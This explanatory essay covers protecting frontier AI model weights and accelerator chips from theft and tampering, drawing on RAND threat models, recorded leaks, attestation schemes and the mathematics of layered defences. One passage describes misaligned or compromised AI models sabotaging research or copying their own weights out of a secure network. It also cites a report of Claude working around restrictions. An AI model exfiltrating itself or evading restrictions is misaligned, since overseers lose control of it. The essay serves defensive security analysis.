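# Multilayer security for frontier AI model weights and chips in transit

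## What is being protected, and where does it travel?

Multilayer security for frontier AI means using several protections against theft of the most capable AI models' weights and the chips that run them. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A developer starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output improves. The resulting file holds most of what the training produced, and anyone who copies it can run the model. The chips are accelerators, processors such as Nvidia's GPUs that do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Both weights and chips sometimes have to move between secured places. Weights move as data over a network or on a drive, while accelerators move as freight, and an attacker can target whichever part of the route is least protected.

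### How big is a set of weights?

Thieves want model weights because a copy lets them avoid the cost of training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) quotes reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a copy, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The developer's monitoring and usage restrictions would not apply to the stolen copy.

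The size of the file is a multiplication:

size in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one learned number. A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte (TB, or 10¹² bytes) at one byte per parameter, and 2 TB at two bytes, a common precision for finished models. Quantization stores each number less precisely. It can reduce the size to half a byte per parameter, or 0.5 TB in total, usually with some loss of quality.

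Companies that keep their weights secret rarely publish file sizes, but anyone can check the formula against models with downloadable weights. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion parameters and fills 758 GB, almost exactly two bytes per parameter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters stored mostly at four bits, so its predicted size is 1.4 TB. The actual download is about 1.56 TB, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. The excess probably comes from scaling factors stored with the four-bit weights and from parts of the model kept at higher precision. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model with about 750 billion weights stored in 337.6 GiB (about 362 GB), slightly under half a byte per weight.

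A frontier model is therefore a file of one to a few terabytes. RAND counted this size in the defender's favour, since a transfer that large is easier to notice and block. That seems right for network transfers but much less so for physical theft, because a portable drive can hold the whole file. The size also depends on the precision of the weights. *K2-Horizon* and *DeepInfer-Mac* differ about fourfold in bytes per weight, so a defender who plans around the full-precision file may overestimate how much a thief has to move if the thief can compress the weights first.

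The hardware needed to run the model afterwards varies even more. iGeeksBlog reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, while *DeepInfer-Mac* is about running a 750-billion-weight model on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. A thief may not need the speed that a company with paying customers needs.

### From the training cluster to the places that serve the model

Weights first exist in the memory of a training cluster, a large group of accelerators working on one model. A frontier model is too big for a single accelerator, so the developer spreads it over many, and data derived from the weights continuously crosses the cables between them. At intervals the cluster also writes a checkpoint, a saved copy that lets training resume after a crash. The *K2-Horizon* team published 68 tagged checkpoints for its largest model. If each is as big as the final weights, they total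 about 51 TB. A secretive developer presumably accumulates a similar collection, and a late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Quantized versions add more copies, and every copy needs guarding.

Copies of the weights go from storage to the data centres where the model answers users' requests, a process called inference. Customers expect the model to be online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate it, as RAND pointed out.

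Most of this movement runs over networks, through encrypted links between sites. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose stricter rules for the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Their draft puts weights in a weight enclave, an isolated part of a network that holds the weights and the few systems allowed to use them, and confines each enclave to one building. Any transfer too large for the enclave's cap on outbound data has to leave on encrypted physical media. The draft leaves open whether long-distance links can resist such an adversary at all, even with several encryption devices in series. It sets out what laboratories would have to prepare for 2028 or 2029 rather than current practice.

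Model weights have already been delivered by hand. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported for Vox that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, for installation on Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on Venado by that August, after the machine had moved to a classified network. Keating does not report whether OpenAI had encrypted the weights. If it had not, only the locks and guards protected them in transit.

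The list of destinations is growing. The Pentagon has discussed placing copies of commercial models in accredited data centres so that companies can train them on classified data (The Decoder, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review). Corporate customers and governments increasingly want frontier models on infrastructure they control, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

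RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed only to serve trained models, with hardware that lets data pass in one direction. RAND says they can be built today with proven technology, but that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Most copies of models will probably remain in more ordinary facilities.

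### From the factory to the scrap dealer

An accelerator passes through many more hands than a file does. A chip designer such as Nvidia sends its design to a foundry, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. A packaging plant cuts the wafers into chips, tests them and joins them to memory. Another manufacturer mounts the packaged chips on boards, and a server maker builds the boards into machines and the machines into racks. The racks then travel by air, sea or road, stopping at warehouses and customs sheds on the way.

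Venado is a fairly simple case. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it in Chippewa Falls, Wisconsin, and delivered it to New Mexico in March 2024 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). It contains about 3,480 Nvidia superchips, many of which combine a general-purpose processor with an accelerator. Those chips had already travelled to Wisconsin from elsewhere.

The hardware is still exposed after delivery, because technicians install the machines, update their firmware (the low-level software that starts a chip and controls it) and remove failed parts, some of which go back to a supplier for repair. In *Building Cybersecurity into the Foundation of AI Export Controls*, Guccione counts manufacturers, exporters, integrators, cloud operators, data-centre administrators, maintenance firms and remote-management staff among those with operational control over restricted hardware. He runs a company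 that sells access-management software, which is a reason to be careful with his remedies, but his list looks hard to dispute.

Supercomputers are retired sooner than they used to be. Keating gives their average life as three to five years, down from five or six. A retired accelerator loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off, but keys burned into the chip remain, as does anything on the server's drives.

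At every handover, a crate could disappear or somebody could open it. A chain of custody records who held an item at each moment, so that the owner can later find out where either happened.

### Keys, proofs and seals

Security engineers sort data by what is happening to it. Data at rest is stored on a drive, data in transit is moving between machines or sites, and data in use is inside a processor that is calculating with it.

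Encryption deals well with the first two conditions. It scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a short secret number, can read it. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so engineers can keep a terabyte secret by guarding 32 bytes, as long as the key travels separately from the data. Detecting changes to the data is a separate job. For that, engineers add a digital signature, a value computed from the data that stops matching if anyone alters even one weight.

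Data in use is harder to protect because ordinary processors have to compute on unencrypted data. Confidential computing is meant to protect it by processing it inside a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual method, in which the hardware encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only when needed for a computation, which protects the data even if an attacker controls the operating system.

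The same guide overstates the protection when it repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset custodian, that such areas are tamper-proof against physical access. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, and Help Net Security calls physical attacks on these chips "real and documented".

All of this rests on a root of trust, the hardware component whose keys and checks every later security check relies on. It wakes first when the chip powers up, and it verifies the next piece of software before letting it run. It also makes attestation possible. An attestation is a signed proof from a device of its identity and of the software it is running. (RAND's guide uses the word more widely, for assurances about a model's fairness or accuracy as well.)

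A standard released in 2026 by OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, uses attestation to control which machines can decrypt a model's weights. The developer ships the weights encrypted and leaves the key with a broker. To load the model, a customer's machine requests a one-time challenge from the broker. The machine's processor, and its accelerator where required, returns signed evidence that ties the challenge to the exact software running there. The broker checks the signatures, whether the certificates behind them have been revoked, and whether the evidence is fresh. If everything matches, the broker releases the key in a form that only that machine can open; otherwise, the weights stay encrypted.

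OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers. Help Net Security explains that the 91 public tests are weaker evidence because they use synthetic certificates and skip the accelerator's cryptographic check.

The hardware itself can be fitted with seals and sensors. Seals provide tamper evidence: they show that somebody opened a device, but only if someone inspects them and knows what an intact seal looks like. Sensors can trigger a tamper response, such as erasing the keys, with nobody present. However, they need power, and a false alarm can destroy something the owner wanted to keep.

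### Copied, missing or altered

Copying model weights leaves the original file in place and the model running, so unless something recorded the transfer, there may be nothing for the owner to notice. Discovering the leak doesn't help much either, because nobody can recall a copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

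Losing encrypted weights is less serious if the key stays secret, though perhaps only for now. Guccione warns of adversaries who store encrypted data today in the hope that quantum computers will later break current public-key encryption. For weights, this risk shrinks the longer decryption takes, because the model becomes outdated in the meantime.

Stealing chips is closer to ordinary theft. The thief gains only the chips the owner loses, an empty slot or a short pallet reveals the theft, and the owner can buy replacements. Diversion, which means moving chips to a buyer or country other than the declared one, is harder to notice because the seller has been paid and the buyer has the chips. Only the government whose export rule the shipment evaded has reason to complain, and it has to find the violation itself.

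Hardware tampered with in transit may trigger no alarm. The shipment can arrive with the right number of items, and the machine can start and pass its tests. The modification can stay inactive until the machine holds something worth stealing.

The security of model weights also depends on how the chips that run them were shipped. Venado reached Los Alamos in March 2024, and the briefcases carrying o3's weights followed under armed escort fourteen months later. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the machine on the road from Wisconsin, but if someone had, the escort would have delivered the weights to a compromised computer. Weights that never leave their building face the same risk, because new chips keep arriving there.

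Attestation should catch many such changes, but not all. An attacker who has extracted a genuine chip's key can produce the same valid signature as the chip, a limit that Help Net Security calls sharp. An altered general-purpose processor could also undermine an untouched accelerator beside it, because memory isolation and code checking on Nvidia's Blackwell generation depend on a protected area in that processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues.

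A thief who copies the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 needs dozens of accelerators to run it at useful speed. A thief who cannot buy those chips legally has a reason to want diverted ones.

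## Who might steal or tamper with them, and how do we know?

A rival laboratory or a foreign intelligence service may want a copy of the weights. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that stealing them would save at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs. A state planning sabotage may prefer to alter the hardware. Cargo thieves want accelerators to resell, and dishonest buyers want those that export rules deny to them or their customers.

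RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft of weights, but the SL5 draft and other later work have adopted its way of ranking attackers.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND groups attacks by the resources behind them into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and the definition of each sets a rough upper limit. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up about protecting research ideas rather than weights, reprints the definitions.

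| Class | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable hacker, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, existing access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
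| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | State resources, including legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

OC2 attackers have ten times the budget of OC1 attackers, but OC3 attackers have a hundred times the budget of OC2. The pattern repeats from OC3 to OC5, so a defence that only just holds against OC4 could next face an attacker with a hundred times the budget.

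A state can appear in either of the bottom two rows. RAND thought that the top cyber powers could run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 operations only a handful of times. Which class a laboratory faces therefore depends on how badly a government wants its model. On cost alone, it seems safe for a frontier laboratory to assume OC4, because a government would spend $10 million to save hundreds of millions. The cost may be even lower because, as RAND points out, states reuse tools and access they have already paid for.

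OC3 covers both criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a senior researcher who has few hacking skills but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories and range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and the military seizure of a building. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most experts who commented thought the vector new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. A theft would usually combine several vectors.

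Experts scored each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker. The score is roughly the chance that the most capable attacker in the class would succeed in a single operation. The assumed target is an average technology company with basic security, plus any specific defence the vector is meant to overcome. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them.

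An attacker who can keep trying has better odds than the score for one operation suggests. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 64 per cent. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, since RAND's scores are not percentages. The calculation also treats attempts as independent, which real ones are not, because a defender who catches one will look harder for the next.

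Some of the 38 attack vectors directly involve storage and hardware. One is a forgotten copy, such as a backup or an old checkpoint. RAND's precedents include a theft that took no hacking skill, in which someone stole a laptop containing records on 17.5 million people from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

Breaking into protective hardware, such as devices that store encryption keys, is much harder. RAND thought that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale would develop the expertise, though it considered skilled states capable of it.

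Tampering with hardware in the supply chain also takes more than money. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated it substantially harder for OC1 and OC2, which lack the necessary physical access, relationships with manufacturers or sustained presence. They gave software supply-chain attacks high scores for every class. Their ratings concerned the theft of research ideas, but someone stealing weights would face much the same obstacles.

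Eight of RAND's 38 attack vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND suspected many companies had never considered these eight, because a company worried only about criminals doesn't need to.

### How far to trust the scores

All of this is expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and two specialised in insider threats. Its breakdown of their backgrounds has no category for freight or chip manufacturing. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average.

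The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They differed widely over physical intrusion, supply chains, human spies, and what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. These areas of disagreement matter most for chips in transit.

RAND also discarded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done. This is sensible, but it would mostly remove low estimates, because records of past attacks can show only that a vector is feasible. It may therefore have pushed some scores up, though the secrecy around state operations probably pushed others down.

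### From scores to security levels

RAND used the scores to help define its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the matching class of attacker. A countermeasure against a vector first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on it. For example, if a vector scores 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, the countermeasure first appears at SL4. RAND also asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

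RAND is more cautious about SL5, its highest security level. It says SL1 to SL4 systems "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, it did not think anyone could build an SL5 system yet.

Expert opinion on the upper levels ranged from a belief that SL3 would hold off every attacker to a belief that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scores cannot resolve this disagreement because they describe attacks on an average company. Predicting how an OC4 attacker would fare against an SL4 system requires a separate judgement, which hardly anyone can test.

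For the SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues assume an adversary whose description matches RAND's OC5 almost word for word, including the 1,000 experts and $1 billion. Because this is the same estimate, the agreement between the two documents is not extra evidence that an operation of that size is likely.

Thiergart and colleagues consider a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose models are worth more for developing their successors than for serving customers. Rival states would have strong reasons to steal such models, or to stop others from having them. The draft therefore covers both theft and sabotage, including poisoning the data that goes into a model.

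### Robbers and dishonest buyers

In one of RAND's examples, intruders overpowered the guard at a Chicago data facility and made off with server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the facility's fourth break-in in two years. RAND classifies the case as an armed break-in, a category it associates with highly trained agents and high costs. But robbers who want only the equipment hardly need state backing, and they can ignore the digital defences because they do not have to read anything on the machines.

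A dishonest buyer needs even less skill. The seller hands over the chips willingly, so most of RAND's attack vectors are irrelevant, and the buyer mainly relies on lying about who will use the chips.

These groups can also work together without knowing it. A cargo thief with no interest in AI can sell chips to a broker, who sells them to a buyer acting for a government. A crude theft is therefore poor evidence that the end user is unsophisticated. An insider at a warehouse or freight company could help any of these groups by revealing which crate holds the accelerators.

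### Weights that leaked, and a model that strangers used

The two weight leaks that RAND counted seem to have started with people who had permission to hold the weights. In early 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for it. James Vincent reported in The Verge that somebody posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024, a model with performance close to GPT-4's appeared online. Carl Franzen reported in VentureBeat that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, had confirmed it was a leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak seems to have required hacking, since each developer had trusted the recipients not to pass on the file.

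A case from April 2026 involved unauthorised access to a model rather than a copy of its weights. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a group interested in unreleased models was using it regularly without permission. One member had legitimate access to Anthropic's systems for evaluation work at another company. The group guessed the model's online location, partly from details leaked in a breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment company.

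Anthropic said it was investigating a report that unauthorized users had accessed Claude Mythos through a vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence the access went further. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the attackers who breached Mercor, a recruiter, got in through a compromised open-source tool. Files from that breach helped the outsiders find the model, which they reached through a contractor.

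The group did not get the weights, so it still depended on servers from which Anthropic could remove it.

The large size of model weights protects them only if somebody is watching for large transfers and can stop them. In the Mercor breach, the thieves allegedly took around 4 TB, more than twice the size of the Kimi K3 download.

All three cases relied on people or companies that the developer had chosen to trust. This fits expert opinion quite well. RAND's interviewees generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, the recruitment or manipulation of people, as the highest-priority threat.

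### States that tamper with equipment

The best evidence of tampering by states comes from other kinds of hardware. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products. According to RAND, this gave them classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. The machines were compromised before they left the factory, so checking for a broken seal on delivery would not have revealed the tampering.

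The best-known evidence of interception in transit is a 2010 document from the US National Security Agency, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in *No Place to Hide* (2014). According to the document, agency staff intercepted shipments of routers and servers bound for surveillance targets, installed hidden implants and sent the repackaged equipment on, so the equipment was compromised during shipping rather than at the factory.

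States also go through suppliers' staff. Yahoo News reported, in an article that RAND cites, that the people behind the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme set up front companies and attacked five vendors. They did this to get a single mechanic with a USB drive into the plant at Natanz.

The evidence against China is weaker. RAND lists supply-chain attacks on server hardware and efforts to use Huawei and ZTE to infiltrate US operations, but describes both as alleged.

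These operations show what states have been willing to do to access ordinary communications, though none involved AI accelerators. An accelerator on its way to a frontier laboratory seems a more tempting target than most routers.

### Attackers with AI, and AI as the attacker

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and AI has since changed what an unskilled person can do. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* draws its evidence from capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into deliberately vulnerable systems. Novices and technical users both found the harder challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and chatbots running the leading models of August 2025. RAND now says that someone with no security expertise can solve all the challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

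Between those results, the models improved and users moved from chatbots that give advice to agents that do the work. Which change made the difference matters little to an attacker. The bigger limitation is that a challenge of this kind has a known solution and usually nobody defending the system. RAND draws a narrower practical conclusion, that novices will soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they cannot already.

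The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) because little was known about how AI helps attackers below expert level.

AI may also narrow the gap between criminals and states. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not know about, so no fix exists. RAND reported in 2024 that a zero-day could cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and it associated a large supply of them with capable states. It warned that defences adequate against an attacker with two zero-days could fail against one with 50. Mozilla's chief technology officer has since said that Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in the latest version of Firefox, according to TechRadar. Many were probably of little use to an attacker, and Mozilla could fix them once it knew. Still, a criminal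 group with access to such a model might obtain something like a state's supply of zero-days. The unauthorised access to Mythos was therefore serious even without a theft of weights.

Physical attacks have probably changed much less than software attacks. A novice with a coding agent still cannot open a crate in a guarded warehouse or place an accomplice in a chip factory. RAND's scores for software attacks by OC1 and OC2 are probably too low now, but its scores for hardware tampering may still be more accurate.

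An AI model could also be the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues consider models that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and models that an outsider has compromised. Such a model might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out of the network. Thiergart and colleagues call this "a distinct form of insider threat". The label fits because a model that does research already works inside the secure network with legitimate permissions, so a barrier against outsiders does not stop it. A security team also cannot vet a model by interviewing former colleagues, as it could with an employee.

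Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides some evidence of milder behaviour, describing Claude working around restrictions with minimal real-world impact. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to cover much of the danger from misaligned models, and their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for that danger.

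### What secrecy hides

Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Those that do become public often do so only years later. RAND gives the example of TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use around the world. Its export version had contained a deliberate weakness since 1995, but the public didn't learn of it until 2023. RAND concludes that counting only detected attacks underestimates what advanced attackers do.

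Outsiders cannot check the experts' claim about secret attacks because only the experts can see the evidence. Some of them also work for agencies or companies that benefit when others take the threat seriously. This is a reason to be cautious about how many attacks there are, but a weaker reason to doubt that they happen, since TETRA and Crypto AG both show that a compromise can stay hidden for decades.

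The recorded AI cases are also a biased sample. We know about the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because somebody posted the weights publicly, and about the Mythos access because somebody spoke to Bloomberg. A thief who kept a copy private would have given nobody a reason to look. We can therefore learn a fair amount from these cases about careless recipients and curious outsiders, but very little about intelligence services. Companies also have reason not to disclose a theft, since doing so could alarm customers and show other attackers what works.

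## When do several layers protect better than one?

RAND asks for more independent layers as its security levels rise, up to eight at SL5. The extra layers help only if they are on the attacker's route and no single event can defeat several of them at once.

### Layers count on the routes they cover

Suppose that to copy a model's weights over the network, a thief has to obtain an administrator's login, break into the weight enclave and get a terabyte or more past the egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave in a given time. These protections are in series, meaning the thief must defeat all three. (Reliability engineers would call them parallel, because the system fails only if all of them fail.) If the layers are independent and each fails against 10 per cent of attacks, the thief succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

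A thief could also get the weights by stealing a backup drive from a storeroom. The login and the egress limit don't protect the drive, so only the storeroom lock and the drive's encryption matter. If those two fail together 5 per cent of the time, a thief who knows this will ignore the network. A fourth network layer might cut the chance of success over the network to 0.01 per cent, but the thief's best chance would still be 5 per cent.

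A company-wide count of layers is therefore a poor measure of protection. A developer could have eight protections while a thief on the easiest route meets only one. The count also depends on the type of loss. Encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive but does not protect stolen accelerators. A seal may reveal tampering with a crate, but it does not stop a buyer who receives the crate intact from reselling the chips.

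The attacker's aim sometimes determines whether components are in series. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives the example of the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers find one another's addresses. An attacker who wants to shut the service down has to disable all 13, while one who wants to corrupt it quietly may need to penetrate only one. Similarly, extra copies of model weights protect a developer against losing the model, but a thief needs to steal only one.

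### What a shared cause costs

If two layers on the same route each fail 10 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, both will fail at once 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from one shared cause, such as a dishonest administrator who controls both. The shared cause occurs 5 per cent of the time and defeats both layers. In the remaining 95 per cent of cases, each layer still has to fail often enough to bring its total to 10 per cent, which works out at 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. The chance that both fail is then:

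0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The pair fails about 5.3 per cent of the time, more than five times as often as the independent pair. More layers of the same kind barely help, as the same calculation shows for larger numbers:

| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | No shared cause | 1 in 100 failures shared | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5.01% |
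| 8 | 0.000001% | 0.1% | 5% |

When all the layers can fail from one shared cause, the attacker's chance of success is never lower than the chance of that cause, however many layers there are. Adding a third layer outside the dishonest administrator's control would reduce the joint failure rate to about 0.53 per cent, far lower than adding one under the administrator's control would.

If four independent layers each fail in one attack in ten, all four will fail together in one attack in 10,000. Unless failures of every layer from a shared cause are rarer than that, going from four layers at RAND's SL4 to eight at SL5 adds almost no protection.

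### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Layers can fail together even when they share no person, part or supplier. David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee showed why in a 1985 paper about programs that receive difficult inputs, and the same reasoning applies to security designs under attack.

Let θ be the chance that a given attack defeats a design chosen at random from all those that competent teams might build. Two teams that work separately each produce a design. Against that one attack, both designs fail with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all the attacks that might come gives:

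E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how widely θ differs from one attack to another. If the layers were independent, the result would be E[θ]² alone. The formula adds the variance to this, and the variance is zero only if every attack is equally hard to stop.

For example, suppose half of all attacks each defeat 2 per cent of designs and the other half each defeat 18 per cent. The average design fails against 10 per cent of attacks, so if failures were independent, two designs would both fail against 1 per cent. The true figure is 1.64 per cent, because two teams struggle with the same attacks even when neither copies from the other.

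Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. They gave the same specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

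Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they would not filter out the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the students' versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs.

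About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. In one case, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. A shared teacher can't explain the pattern, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. The students also largely agreed about which parts of the problem were difficult, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation well.

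The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA complained of a "casual programming process", and he and three former students variously argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the rules for keeping programmers apart too loose. They thought a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment with six versions, in which the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

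*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. It adds that the UCLA group had not published how often its versions failed together. Knight and Leveson chose which criticisms to quote, so their opponents may have had better ones. But they could also cite *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports a NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities. That project, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

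Diversity still helps. On average, a single version in the 1986 experiment failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote among three versions failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting therefore greatly reduced failures, but left about 40 times as many as independence would have. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, so neither ratio should be applied to locks or encryptors.

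Testing cannot easily show whether the layers of a very strong system fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. Eight security layers present the same difficulty, because nobody can stage a hundred million attacks to see whether all eight fail together only once.

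Cost used to be another obstacle to writing several versions. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made extra versions so cheap that people are experimenting with them again. Versions written by the same model may well have the same flaws, which would make the model a common cause of failure.

### Attackers who choose

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is the right tool for reasoning about even deliberate attacks, because the defender does not know when the next one will come or what form it will take. Some security engineers think probability does not apply, because an attacker chooses an attack on purpose, whereas ordinary program inputs are not meant to cause harm.

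This seems right, though a well-informed attacker can make the average misleading. In the example above, an attacker who knows which attacks are hard to stop will use only those. Two designs then both fail 3.24 per cent of the time (0.18 × 0.18), about twice the average of 1.64 per cent.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of making layers fail apart:

- Separation keeps shared causes away from the layers, for example by giving them different power supplies or different staff. Independence is the best result it can achieve.
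- Forced diversity requires the layers to use different methods or products, so that an unavoidable common influence affects them differently. Two encryptors from different suppliers are an example.
- Tailored diversity makes each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others.

They also give a more general formula for two layers, A and B:

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

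Q_A and Q_B are the layers' average failure rates. The covariance is positive when the same attacks tend to defeat both layers and negative when each layer tends to stop the attacks that defeat the other. Two layers can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose layer A fails against 2 per cent of software attacks and 18 per cent of physical ones, while layer B has these rates reversed. If the two kinds of attack are equally common, each layer fails against 10 per cent of attacks overall. But if their failures are otherwise independent, both layers fail against only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36 per cent of attacks of either kind, so the attacker gains nothing by switching between them.

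Someone choosing two layers should therefore not simply pick the two with the best average scores. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of an attack, and recommend measuring them separately for each type of attack. They admit that nobody can know θ for every possible attack and that their results are "rough and imprecise", and they offer no data from real attacks. Their argument is more useful for deciding what to ask about a pair of layers than for calculating how much protection the pair gives.

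Adding layers can also make an attack more expensive. Littlewood and Strigini note that if an attacker needs a separate password for each of several servers, every server adds work, but if the servers all share a flaw, an attacker who has exploited it once can break into the rest with almost no extra effort. Suppose that defeating one layer costs $300,000. Defeating three unrelated layers would cost $900,000, which is still within the $1 million budget of an OC3 attacker. Defeating three layers that run the same flawed software might cost little more than $300,000. Even the costs of unrelated layers only add together, so an attacker with ten times the budget can afford to defeat ten times as many.

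### When extra protection backfires

This section has so far assumed that adding a layer leaves the existing ones unchanged. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned that assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after American nuclear sites responded to the September 11 attacks by deploying more guards. He argued that more guards could reduce security.

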